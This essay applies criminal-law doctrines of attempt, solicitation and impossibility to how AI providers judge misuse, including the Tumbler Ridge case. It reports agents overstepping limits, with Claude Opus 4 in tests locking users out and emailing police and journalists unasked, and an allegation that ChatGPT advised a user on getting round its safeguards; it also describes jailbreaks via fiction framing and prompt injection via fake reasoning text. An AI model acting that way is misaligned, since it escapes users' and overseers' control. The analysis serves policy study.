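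Valle said it was all role-play. He had met the others on Dark Fetish Net, a website with tens of thousands of members, where his profile read, "no matter what I say, it is all fantasy". FBI agents went through thousands of his messages and picked out about 40 conversations as real. An agent testified that they classed any chat containing the word "fantasy" as fantasy, and classed other chats as real if the participants shared details of actual women and said they were serious.

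Prosecutors also had evidence from outside the chats. Valle had searched for women in a police database and found a recipe for chloroform. He had gone to see some of the women, though he took his wife and baby to brunch with one of them. A jury convicted him in March 2013. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, overturned the conspiracy verdict in June 2014. In 2015 a majority of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed with Gardephe.

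The appeals judges could find no real difference between Valle's fantasy chats and his supposedly real ones, as the long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit rules for accused 'cannibal cop'* show. In both, he haggled over kidnapping fees, claimed to be watching victims and discussed chloroform and ropes. The supposedly real plans had fantastic features too, including a mountain cabin and a human-sized oven that he didn't own, and nobody complained when the date for a kidnapping passed without one. The judges held that the link between fantasy and intent is "too tenuous" for fantasy alone to prove anything, and that the other evidence was not enough to prove intent either. They ruled that no reasonable juror could be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that Valle meant to kidnap anyone, which is not the same as finding him harmless.

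Judge Chester Straub dissented. According to Newsday (2015), Straub thought it only mattered that Valle had agreed online with another man to kidnap a particular woman, and that a reasonable juror could have believed he planned to do it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York had made a related argument in its *Reply Brief for the United States of America* (2015), that people who fantasise about crimes sometimes commit them and that real killers boast absurdly, as the Columbine school killers did when they wrote about crashing a hijacked plane into New York. Prosecutors also objected that Gardephe had judged each piece of evidence separately and found each one insufficient, when the jury was entitled to consider them together.

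That last objection is reasonable, but the argument about fantasists is weaker. Prosecutors cited a study of sexually motivated criminals, 81% of whom had long had violent sexual fantasies before their crimes. The court needed to know how many people who fantasise go on to offend, but the figure gives the share of offenders who fantasise. With tens of thousands of members on one website, the share of fantasists who offend could be tiny even if every offender had such fantasies.

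Evidence of a plan rather than a fantasy in Valle's case would have included a rented van, a plane ticket for one of his correspondents abroad, a victim's true surname, or an angry message when she failed to arrive. Gardephe thought it significant that nobody had taken any concrete step in the real world. The Model Penal Code similarly requires a "substantial step" for an attempt. The software developer Patrick Naughton also claimed that his online chats were fantasy, but he had allegedly flown from Seattle to Los Angeles to meet someone he had been told was a thirteen-year-old girl. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and Naughton later pleaded guilty.

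### Stories told to a model

Someone who role-plays a kidnapping with a model is further from a conspiracy than Valle was, because no other person is involved who might help carry it out. The provider also sees none of the evidence that could have settled Valle's case. If it had to prove intent as a prosecutor does, it could hardly ever act on a chat log alone.

A provider also can't rely on whether users label their requests as fiction. The FBI's test depended on whether people used the word "fantasy", and anyone can type that word. Jailbreakers present requests as stories because models are more likely to comply with fiction, while many people who write fiction with a model never say so. Real names are better evidence, but Valle's admitted fantasies also involved real women and their photographs. A reviewer should worry more about a detail that the story doesn't need, such as the time a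 real ex-husband leaves his office.

The oven in Valle's chats existed only in the story, but if a model writes a working recipe for a nerve agent into fiction, people can still use it. So the model should refuse to give the recipe to anyone, and it doesn't have to work out whether the user is really a novelist. Intent matters only when the provider considers acting against the user.

The novelist in Case B wants readers to believe in a poisoning. That takes symptoms, a frightened household and a plausible detective, but rarely the exact dose or a way to evade a toxicology test. The two rewordings may not be attempts at a bypass, since anyone a model misunderstands will try to explain again. A good response would offer the scene without the method. If the novelist accepts it and continues the chapter, there is nothing to sanction. If the user drops the characters and keeps asking about the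 dose, the fiction starts to look like a pretext, although some novelists are obsessive about research.

### Research without permission

The security researcher in Case E intends to bypass the safeguards and says so, but does not have permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should protect such people anyway. It adapts a US Department of Justice definition, under which good-faith research is done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, is carried out in a way designed to avoid harm, and produces results that are used primarily to promote safety.

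Longpre and others ask for two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action by the company if they follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could make the technical safe harbour workable by letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a research account, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. In 2025, Longpre and others also proposed a system for outsiders to report flaws in AI models.

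Longpre and colleagues write that without such protection, researchers delay their work, share findings only with friends, or study milder attacks because testing dangerous ones could get their accounts banned. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the proposal, but it is plausible. Academics publish under their own names and need their accounts for other work, so the threat of a ban deters them more than it deters a criminal who can open a new account with another email address.

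Providers have partly addressed this problem. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection cover exceptions to the usage policy and the company's testing and verification programmes. Verification lets a provider check who someone is and why they need an answer before they make the attempt, which is much easier than working it out from a log afterwards. But it protects only people the company has approved. Longpre and colleagues consider company-run access programmes an inadequate substitute for a safe harbour, partly because personal connections seem to help applicants get in. The researcher in Case E, who has no such approval, would still be breaking OpenAI's rules.

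Bad actors will also say they are researchers, so a provider should give no weight to a claim that someone types into a chat. Under the proposal, though, a university or nonprofit could vouch for the person beforehand. The definition also depends partly on conduct that leaves traces. A suspended researcher can produce a draft paper, a test plan or an email reporting the flaw, all dated before the suspension, while a poisoner would have trouble finding any. The model can also still refuse requests from an account that stays open. Some risk remains, because an impostor who got through the vetting would have more tries at the safeguards and less fear of a ban.

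Case E therefore depends on what the researcher does with the flaw. Reporting it first and withholding the working prompts until the company has had time to respond would fit the definition of good faith. Someone who posts the prompts on the first day may not want to harm anyone, but knows that strangers could use them, which looks like recklessness. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether to notify a company before publishing, so a provider that wants to hold people to a disclosure rule has to publish it.

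### Attempts that the account holder did not make

Sometimes an account's owner never wanted anything forbidden, and someone else was using the account. Under the Model Penal Code, nobody is guilty of an offence unless their conduct includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something they were able to do. If a thief logs into a stolen account and asks for ransomware, the owner has done neither. A user who did make the request can easily claim to have been hacked, but a provider can check that claim against evidence the user didn't write, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a recent password change. Locking the account until the owner proves their identity stops a thief as quickly as a ban would, without punishing the victim.

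Hidden instructions are harder to spot. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads them may follow them instead of the user's. Someone who asked for a summary of a report could then appear to have requested something different. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showing that models are bad at distinguishing the sources of a text. The researchers appended passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning, and some models treated these as their own thoughts. Rewording the passages to remove that style reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 61% to 10%. A reviewer therefore shouldn't rely on the model's account of who asked for what, and should check whether the request arrived in the user's message or in a file the model had opened.

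Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a command line, can also go beyond their instructions. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, which Willison also describes, researchers placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong and told it to "take initiative". It frequently took drastic steps that nobody had specifically requested, including locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and police.

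The Model Penal Code's rule on possession suggests a way to decide when users are responsible for what an agent does. Under the rule, people are responsible for having a forbidden object if they knowingly obtained it, or if they knew they had it for long enough to get rid of it. By analogy, users are responsible for what they told the agent to do, and for what they watched it do when they could have stopped it. A user who tells an agent to get into a competitor's database "whatever it takes" would be responsible for the break-in, but a user who only asked it to tidy a spreadsheet, and was away when it broke in, would not.

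## When preparation becomes an attempt

A user who clearly means harm may still be a long way from causing it. Criminal law does not punish most people who plan a crime but never commit it. To convict someone of an attempt, a court needs an act as well as an intent, and the act must have gone far enough toward the crime. Conduct that is too early or too ambiguous to count is mere preparation.

Courts and legislatures disagree about when preparation becomes an attempt. Setting that point early lets the police stop more dangerous people in time, but it also catches people who would have given up on their own. An AI provider faces a similar choice when someone in a chat seems to be working up to misuse.

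### Five places to draw the line

Under the strictest test, an attempt begins with the last act that depends on the offender. The test goes back to R v Eagleton, an English case of 1855. Eagleton, a baker, had a contract to supply bread to the poor. He handed out underweight loaves and turned in the vouchers for them, and the authorities credited him in their books. He had not yet been paid, but he had nothing left to do, so the judges held that he had attempted to get the money by fraud. Doing the last act is enough for an attempt, but if it were always necessary, a poisoner who planned to kill with ten small doses could not be charged with attempted murder until she had given the tenth.

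Under the dangerous proximity test, an attempt begins when the crime is so near that it will probably happen unless somebody steps in. In People v. Rizzo (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. Police grew suspicious, followed them, and arrested them. New York's highest court overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not found the person they planned to rob.

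The Massachusetts judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had applied similar reasoning in Commonwealth v. Peaslee (1901). Peaslee had prepared a building so that it needed only a light to burn down. He offered to pay an employee to light it, but the employee refused. Later the two drove toward the building, and Peaslee turned back about a quarter of a mile away. Holmes thought a jury could have convicted Peaslee of an attempt, although he still had time to change his mind. But the court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not charged the right acts. Holmes also thought that how close a person must come to committing the crime depends partly on how much alarm the crime causes. *Attempt*, a Congressional Research Service overview of US federal law, reports the similar view that preparation becomes an attempt sooner when the crime is more serious.

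In R v Barker (1924), the New Zealand judge John Salmond proposed that an act is an attempt only if it shows the criminal intent by itself, without help from a confession. Under this test, buying matches to burn a haystack is not an attempt, since people buy matches every day for innocent reasons. The English scholar J. W. C. Turner suggested imagining a silent film of what the person did and stopping it to see whether the audience could tell what he was trying to do. Glanville Williams, another English scholar, objected that a man who strikes a match beside a haystack may only be lighting his pipe. New Zealand's parliament dropped the test in 1961.

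The Model Penal Code requires a substantial step, meaning conduct that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. What the person has already done matters more than what remains to be done. Conduct that can be enough under Section 5.01 includes searching for the victim, scouting the planned location, or having materials that could serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances. Rizzo's gang was searching for its victim, so a jury applying the Code could have convicted him. The jury instructions of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, include a more recent case in which a man who wanted to join the Islamic State had bought tickets to Turkey, collected his boarding passes and headed for airport security. The court agreed that this was a substantial step.

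England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". If the judge finds that the evidence could meet that standard, the jury decides whether it does. In R v Jones (1990), a man got into his rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him. He still had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger, but the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted murder. In R v Campbell (1991), police arrested a man with an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from the door of a post office he had planned to rob. The same court overturned his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in, though the conviction would probably have stood under the Model Penal Code.

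### When there is nothing but talk

All five tests grew out of cases involving physical acts, such as baking, driving or carrying something, but a provider usually has only words as evidence. In a case about an internet chat room, the American judge Richard Posner considered how much words alone can prove.

In *United States v. Gladish* (Posner, 2008), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a jury's conviction of a 35-year-old man for attempting to entice a minor. He had proposed sex in explicit terms to a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl at the other end of Indiana. He also talked about travelling to meet her in a couple of weeks, but made no arrangements.

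Posner began with the reason for punishing failed attempts, which is to take dangerous people out of circulation before they do harm. A person shows that they are dangerous, and not "all hot air", by taking a substantial step toward the crime. Saying that you want to kill someone isn't enough, "because most such talk doesn't lead to action". If speech could be the step, a man who kept announcing that he was going to rob a bank would be guilty of attempted bank robbery, even if he did nothing else.

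Little more would have been needed. Posner lists agreeing on a time and place, reserving a hotel room, buying a gift, and buying a bus or train ticket, "especially one that is nonrefundable". Each of these steps commits the person to something outside the conversation.

The ruling left much room for argument about what counts as a substantial step, which Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Week in Review, Part II* (2008) calls "a rather vague standard". The same court soon had to apply it to two more men caught in online stings. Derek Davey had driven to where he believed the girl lived. Donald Zawada never set a firm time or place, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Donald Zawada*. The Indiana Lawyer's *Men took substantial steps to commit crime* reports that the judges found a substantial step in both cases. In Zawada's case, they also had to consider whether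 he had raised the objection in time, so it may be weaker evidence of how firm a plan must be.

Gladish won only half his case, because his ten-year sentence for sending the supposed girl an obscene video stood. Similarly, a user who has no intention of doing what they describe may still have broken a provider's rules.

### One conversation under five tests

Suppose that Owen, who is invented, has fallen out with his former business partner. Over a week he sends a model the following messages.

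1. On Monday he asks how insurers investigate fires.
2. On Tuesday he writes that his former partner cheated him, names the partner's boatyard and asks for help burning it down. The model refuses.
3. On Wednesday he writes that he will do it on Saturday, when the night watchman is away.
4. On Thursday he writes that he has bought what he needs.
5. On Saturday, close to midnight, he writes that he is parked outside the gate with everything in the car.

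The log ends there.

| Test | When Owen meets it |
|---|---|
| Last act | After the log ends, when he starts the fire |
| Dangerous proximity | On Saturday, at the gate |
| Conduct that speaks for itself | Probably after the log ends, when he carries the materials inside |
| Substantial step | Probably on Thursday, with the purchase |
| More than merely preparatory | Probably after the log ends, when he enters the yard |

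Owen is closer to an attempt than Rizzo was, because his target, a boatyard, has a fixed location. But the audience of Turner's silent film would see only a man sitting in a parked car, and Campbell got within a yard of his target without committing an attempt. Owen's purchase resembles the ticket in Posner's list, but the case for an attempt is weaker if he bought ordinary goods and took them home, because the Code's examples concern materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances or that the person has brought near the scene.

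Owen meets none of the tests on Tuesday or Wednesday, although by then he has named a target and a date. Many people would want the provider to act before Thursday, and they would be right. The tests are for deciding when a state may convict Owen of attempted arson, and a provider's decisions have milder consequences.

The log also contains only Owen's word for the later steps. He could have typed "I've bought it" without buying anything, perhaps because he was lonely and wanted a reaction. A photograph of the receipt would be better evidence. On the other hand, a provider has a plain statement of purpose, which Salmond wanted to do without. Without Tuesday's message, Owen would appear only to have taken an interest in insurance and gone shopping that week.

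### Is asking the model the crucial step?

A person with a grudge, some money and a place to work may lack only instructions, and a model might supply in a minute what would take months to learn. Once such a user sends the request, they have done everything they can to get the instructions. In one case Posner discusses, a man called Goetzke had written letters to lure a boy he already knew back to Montana. The court counted the letters as a substantial step, partly because writing and telephoning were the most he could realistically do from where he was. Someone might argue that a would-be poisoner's request is a substantial step for the same reason, since the poisoner can do nothing until the model answers.

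But several difficult steps lie between having instructions and poisoning someone, and the user could drop the plan at any of them. A prompt is also weaker evidence of intent than a nonrefundable ticket, because people rarely pay for trips they don't mean to take, whereas anyone can type a question about poison in seconds and soon forget it.

That reply fails when the model's output is itself the harm, or very nearly. A user who asks for a finished threatening letter to an ex-wife only has to send it. A user who tells an agent to break into a company's network has nothing left to do, and if the agent refuses, the user is in much the same position as Eagleton with his loaves. So a provider should look at which steps remain between the answer and the harm. The request is preparation if several difficult steps remain and an attempt if none do, even if the user phrased it casually.

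### Asking another person, and asking a machine

Asking someone to help with a crime is a separate offence called solicitation, which is complete as soon as the person asks, even if the other person refuses. Under section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits solicitation by commanding, encouraging or requesting another person to commit a crime, or to become an accomplice in one, with the purpose of bringing that crime about. Peaslee's offer to his employee would qualify, even though the employee turned him down.

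A model doesn't count as the other person, because the Code's definition of a person covers only human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. If it did count, every sincere request for help with a murder would be a complete crime, without any argument about substantial steps. One could argue that the user has asked the company, which is a corporation, but the user isn't trying to recruit anyone who works there and would usually be alarmed to learn that an employee was reading.

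The reasons for the offence don't apply well to chatbots either. Asking a person to commit a crime is dangerous because it may give the idea to someone who would never have thought of it, and who may go ahead even if the asker loses interest. A chatbot that has refused a request doesn't act on it later.

The Code's examples of a substantial step also include soliciting an innocent agent, someone who carries out part of the crime without knowing it, such as a courier who delivers a poisoned cake. Asking a model to explain a poison doesn't fit this example, even though the model can't be guilty of anything. The example covers only conduct that is an element of the crime, as delivering the cake might be, and explaining a poison is not an element of murder. And the courier is innocent because nobody told him the cake was poisoned, while a user who asks a model outright for help with a killing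 has stated the purpose.

A model can refuse a request or suggest a better way to commit a crime. Asking one for help therefore reveals more about a person than owning a crowbar does, and could help them more. A model may still be simply a tool, like a search engine or a crowbar, and people don't solicit tools. Providers don't need to wait for lawyers to settle this, because their own rules already work like a law of solicitation when they forbid the request itself.

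### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known case of a provider drawing the line between preparation and attempt ended in a mass killing. In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

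OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. According to one of the later lawsuits, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers found that the user had broken the company's rules, and the company banned the account. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referring the case to the police.

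About a dozen employees debated that decision, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper citing the Journal's account. OpenAI's reason for limiting referrals to cases of imminent risk was that broader alerts could do unintended harm. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports plaintiffs' allegations that the investigators recommended telling the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the department's head had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced it.

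Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after police had released her name.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted them two days after the shooting.

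In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that under its current rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

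### Target, means and timing

The letter also explains that OpenAI had made its criteria for a referral "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing of planned violence in a chat. The earlier criteria therefore gave those three details a good deal of weight, though the letter doesn't specify whether reviewers needed all of them.

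A reviewer who looks for a target, means and timing is applying something close to the dangerous proximity test, because each detail helps show how much the person still has to do. Someone who has a gun, a place and a date has little left to arrange. Rizzo had the means and the day but couldn't find his target, and the court overturned his conviction.

The test works much worse for a provider than for the police. The officers who followed Rizzo's car could see that he hadn't found the man he was looking for. A provider sees only what the user chooses to type, so the user may have set a date that never appears in the log. Details can also mislead in the other direction, since people who are only fantasising often supply plenty of them. And a user who knows that reviewers look for these details can leave them out.

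The flexible criteria moved OpenAI part of the way toward a substantial-step test. Reviewers may now rely on other signs that a person is serious, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But OpenAI kept the imminence requirement in its April 2026 statement on community safety, so officially it has changed only the evidence that can meet the threshold. In practice, the threshold must have dropped too if the account that fell short in June 2025 would lead to a referral now.

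The company had started on these changes before the killings. In the letter, which came sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that it had brought in the experts "several months ago". OpenAI had also published a summary of its policy in August 2025, two months after the ban. The summary, which Mother Jones quotes, said the company "may" refer imminent threats to the police. By April 2026, OpenAI's wording was that it does notify them.

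### What is still unknown, and the trouble with hindsight

Whether the reviewers decided badly in June 2025 depends on what they read, and by early December 2026 the public had seen only parts of it. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) describes a September article in Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources, reporting that OpenAI closed the first account over mass-killing scenarios set in a well-known real mall. If so, the log did contain something like a target, though not the one she eventually attacked. The article also reported that ChatGPT advised her on the second account about how to get around its safeguards.

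On 3 December a US judge ordered the release of court documents describing the chats, with narrow redactions for weapons advice and references to third parties, while the parties continued to argue over the complete logs. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) reports that an amended complaint alleges the chatbot repeatedly wrote stories for the shooter in which she committed gun violence. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot refused her requests over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help over 500 times.

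Both versions could be true. Someone can be refused 1,800 times and still get her stories through other attempts. It is unclear how many of the refusals came before the ban, so it is also unclear how alarming the account looked to the people who had to decide what to do about it.

The reviewers also didn't know how it would end. Anyone reading about the account now knows it belonged to a murderer, so details that once looked like morbid fiction start to look like plans. To judge the reviewers fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI flagged for gun violence in the same months, how many of them closely resembled this one, and how many of those users went on to hurt anybody. OpenAI does not appear to have published these numbers. If thousands of similar accounts led to no violence, the reviewers may have applied a reasonable rule and had terrible luck. If there were only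 twenty similar accounts, the decision not to call the police is much harder to defend.

The best evidence against OpenAI here is that some of its staff wanted to call the police before they knew the outcome. Even so, it would help to know how often staff had argued for a referral in cases where no harm followed, because newspapers don't report those cases.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. According to Mother Jones, the local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them, though these were not the guns she used. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. A report from OpenAI would have reached officers who already had several warning signs, and it might or might not have led them to act.

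OpenAI could test its new criteria without hindsight bias by giving reviewers a batch of old flagged accounts, including this one, with the outcomes removed, and counting how many they would refer. Its statement that it would refer the account today means little unless readers know how many harmless users it would also refer.

### The nerve agent and the school

Each of the 300 refused requests for help with a nerve agent in Case C is a complete breach of the provider's rules, but together they meet none of the five tests for an attempt to kill people. Even with an answer, the user would have to take several difficult steps to kill anyone, and the log contains no evidence that they have taken any of them. A prosecutor could argue that so many requests strongly corroborate a purpose, but in Posner's example, a man who repeatedly says he plans to rob a bank has still not attempted to rob it.

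A court might still draw the line earlier than usual because the harm would be so great, and legislatures sometimes do this explicitly. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, for example, makes any act in preparation for terrorism a crime if the person intends to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it. That still requires intent, and in Case C nobody knows who is typing or why. The provider has good reason to restrict the account and have a person read the whole conversation for signs of activity outside the chat, such as a message about a supplier or a rented workshop, which would change the case more than another hundred rewordings.

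In Case D, the user who described attacking a named school wrote an hour later that they did not mean it. Even without that second message, the case would not meet any of the tests for an attempt. It closely resembles Posner's example of the man who says he is planning to rob a bank.

Case D has a target but no means or timing, so under strict criteria a reviewer would probably have closed the account and taken no further action. Under the flexible criteria, the missing details don't decide the case, and the reviewer would check the rest of the account for weeks of talk about the same school, a grievance against someone there, or questions about its opening hours. A single outburst with none of these around it is still empty talk. But the provider should find out within the hour whether there is more, because a case involving a named school is too serious to leave in a queue over the weekend.

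### One threshold or several

A single threshold would have some advantages. Users could understand it, reviewers would apply it more consistently, and a provider couldn't quietly ban people for conduct it wouldn't be willing to report to the police.

A provider's possible responses to misuse require different evidence and do different amounts of harm when they are mistaken. A model can refuse a request by judging only what the answer could be used for, and a mistaken refusal wastes a few minutes of the user's time. Before sending the police to someone's door, a provider has to judge the person, and a mistake may be frightening or worse. Criminal justice also uses more than one threshold. The officers in Rizzo needed only a suspicion to follow the car, long before a court could have convicted the men inside. OpenAI likewise separates its decisions, so its investigators can review a case without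 referring it to the police.

The Tumbler Ridge case exposed a weakness in that arrangement. The account met the threshold for a ban but not for a referral, so OpenAI banned a user who worried some of its own staff and then lost track of her. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an effort to limit corporate risk, and to let the person "go use some alternative chatbot". That may be unfair to the people who made the decision, but a ban ends the conversation in which further warning signs would have appeared. A provider that bans someone over violence should therefore reconsider a referral based on the whole record, and watch more carefully than usual for the person's return.

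In deciding whether to make a referral, a provider should demand less evidence of nearness as the possible harm grows, because nearness is hard to measure and waiting for it may mean waiting too long. It should always require evidence of purpose, however terrible the subject, because a frightening topic leads reviewers to see a plan in a piece of fiction. By that standard, Owen's provider should have had a person reading his conversation on Tuesday, when he named the boatyard. A referral on Wednesday would have been defensible, since he had stated his purpose and set a date. By Thursday, when he wrote that he had bought what he needed, it would have been hard to justify not calling the police.

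## Attempts that could not have succeeded

The tests for preparation measure how far a person got, but someone can take every step and still have no chance of success. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket acts just as a successful thief would, but there is nothing to steal. Lawyers call this impossibility, and courts disagreed for more than a century about whether it should excuse the defendant. AI providers face a similar problem when a user asks for something that the model would not or could not have supplied.

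### Three kinds of impossibility

In factual impossibility, a person tries to commit a real crime, but a fact they don't know about prevents it. The classic example is a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. *People v Dlugash* (New York Court of Appeals, 1977) describes another, in which a man fired into the room where his intended victim usually slept. One bullet hit the pillow, but the victim was sleeping elsewhere in the house that night. The man was still liable for attempted murder.

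Legal impossibility occurs when a person does something lawful while believing it is a crime. In *Once More unto the Breach*, Hasnas (2002) imagines Laura and Frank, who go deer hunting on 31 October, the last day of the season, to protest hunting laws. Laura thinks the season closed on 15 October, so she is defying a ban that doesn't exist and has attempted no crime. Frank thinks it is already 1 November. If he were right, he would be breaking a real law, so most American states could convict him of an attempt.

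Inherent impossibility covers attempts whose method could never work for anyone. Hasnas's example is Jean-Claude, a Haitian refugee who recognises a former member of the secret police. Jean-Claude goes home, makes a doll of him and drives a needle through its heart, expecting this to kill the man.

### How the defence disappeared

American courts used to accept legal impossibility, but not factual impossibility, as a defence to a charge of attempt. The rule was unclear in practice because judges applied the word "legal" to much more than mistakes like Laura's. In People v. Jaffe (1906), a man received goods that he believed were stolen, when their owner actually had control of them. New York's highest court held that he had not attempted to receive stolen property, because the property wasn't stolen. The court could just as easily have called his mistake factual, like the pickpocket's.

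Hasnas thinks the old decisions were more consistent than they look, because they depended on whether the mistake stopped the person from getting what they wanted. A pickpocket who knew the pocket was empty would have tried another one. Jaffe got the goods he wanted, and would have had no reason to act differently if he had known the truth. Hasnas would keep the defence for people like Jaffe, because he thinks moral blame alone doesn't justify criminal punishment. Few legislatures agreed, and by his count thirty-seven states had explicitly abolished the defence by 2002.

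In 1967, New York abolished the impossibility defence for anyone who could have committed the crime had the facts been as they believed. Its highest court first applied the new statute to Melvin Dlugash. One night in December 1973, his friend Joe Bush shot Michael Geller three times in a quarrel over rent. A few minutes later, Dlugash fired about five more bullets into Geller's head. Prosecutors could not prove that Geller was still alive by then, so they could not prove murder. But a jury could conclude that Dlugash thought Geller was alive, so he was liable for attempted murder.

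England took longer to settle the matter. Under section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a court can convict someone of attempting an impossible crime, and must judge their intent by the facts as they believed them to be. But in Anderton v Ryan (1985), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, acquitted a woman who had bought a video recorder she wrongly believed was stolen. Lord Bridge, one of the judges, wrote that her act was innocent despite her guilty mind.

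Bridge changed his mind a year later. The House of Lords' *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986) concerned a man who had agreed to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and distribute them for £1,000. He told customs officers that he had believed the packages held heroin or cannabis, but they held snuff or something similar. The judges upheld his convictions and overruled *Anderton v Ryan*. Bridge now argued that every failed attempt looks innocent if we ignore what the person intended. Stabbing a bolster in a bed is attempted murder if the attacker thinks it is an enemy, but not if the attacker knows it is a bolster.

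This approach also covers some silly cases, such as a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand while meaning to steal somebody else's. The Law Commission, which had proposed the reform, accepted that he would be guilty in theory but thought nobody would prosecute him. It said the same about people who buy cheap goods wrongly believing they are stolen, but prosecutors later charged Mrs Ryan with doing this. A provider that forbids every attempt, trusting its reviewers to ignore the silly ones, also risks seeing some of those punished.

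### Hopeless methods

Without the old defence, Jean-Claude could be charged with attempted murder. Section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code covers people like him, whose attempts are hopeless and harmless, as does Pennsylvania's power of dismissal. Under the Code, the court must treat the offence as less serious, and in extreme cases it may dismiss the charge. Arkansas makes such hopelessness a full defence, according to the copy of its statute in PocketLaw's *Mitigation*.

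Both the conduct and the person have to be harmless. Sticking a needle in a doll endangers nobody, but if Jean-Claude would buy a gun once he saw the doll hadn't worked, he is still dangerous.

German law puts more weight on what the person failed to understand. Under section 23(3) of the *Criminal Code* (1998), a court may reduce or waive the penalty if the offender, through gross ignorance, didn't realise that the attempt could never have worked. Someone who tried to bring down an airliner with a catapult might qualify. The American rule suits an AI provider better, because a chatbot can supply the knowledge the user lacks.

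### Locked doors, empty pockets and spells

A refusal is like a locked door, since burglars who find a door locked have still tried to break in, and what they came for is still inside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted partners can use Mythos, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable may therefore block a request that Mythos could answer, so the block doesn't make the request impossible in any of the three senses.

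But many people who make a blocked request think it is allowed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, which are harmless conversations wrongly treated as misuse. The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both good and harm. Many requests that the model blocked in July would have gone through a month later, so a block in July was weak evidence that the user had done anything wrong.

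A user who asks for something real, and fails only because the model can't supply it, is like a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. If the model makes up an answer, the user is closer to Shivpuri, who had a bag of snuff that he took for heroin. In both cases, the user's purpose is as bad as it would have been if the attempt had succeeded.

Providers should distinguish between two kinds of hopeless attempt that resemble trying to harm someone by magic. In the first, a user types a made-up "unlock code" and then asks how to make a real nerve agent. In the second, a user has a jailbreak that works but asks how to make a zombie virus from a video game. The first user wants something that could kill people and may find a better method, so under the Model Penal Code's rule the person might still be dangerous even though the conduct isn't. The second user wants something that doesn't exist.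 Reviewers also need technical help to recognise codes that could never work, because strings of apparent gibberish have sometimes worked as jailbreaks.

A user who tricks a model into telling filthy jokes breaks the provider's rules but attempts no crime, so the provider should not describe that user as a would-be criminal in its records. Other users break no rule but think they do. For example, a nurse might hide an ordinary question about overdoses inside a story because she expects a refusal. If the model would have answered the plain question, she had no safeguard to get around, and the disguise shouldn't count against her.

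### "The safeguard worked, so there is nothing to answer"

Someone who wants providers to leave failed attempts alone could argue that a provider is responsible for what its model helps people do. On this view, when the model refuses, it helps nobody, so the provider has done its job and what the user hoped to do is none of its business.

This is a sensible way to treat most refusals. Investigating everyone a filter blocked would be a poor use of time, and most of them would resent it. But the argument holds only if the refusal ended the attempt.

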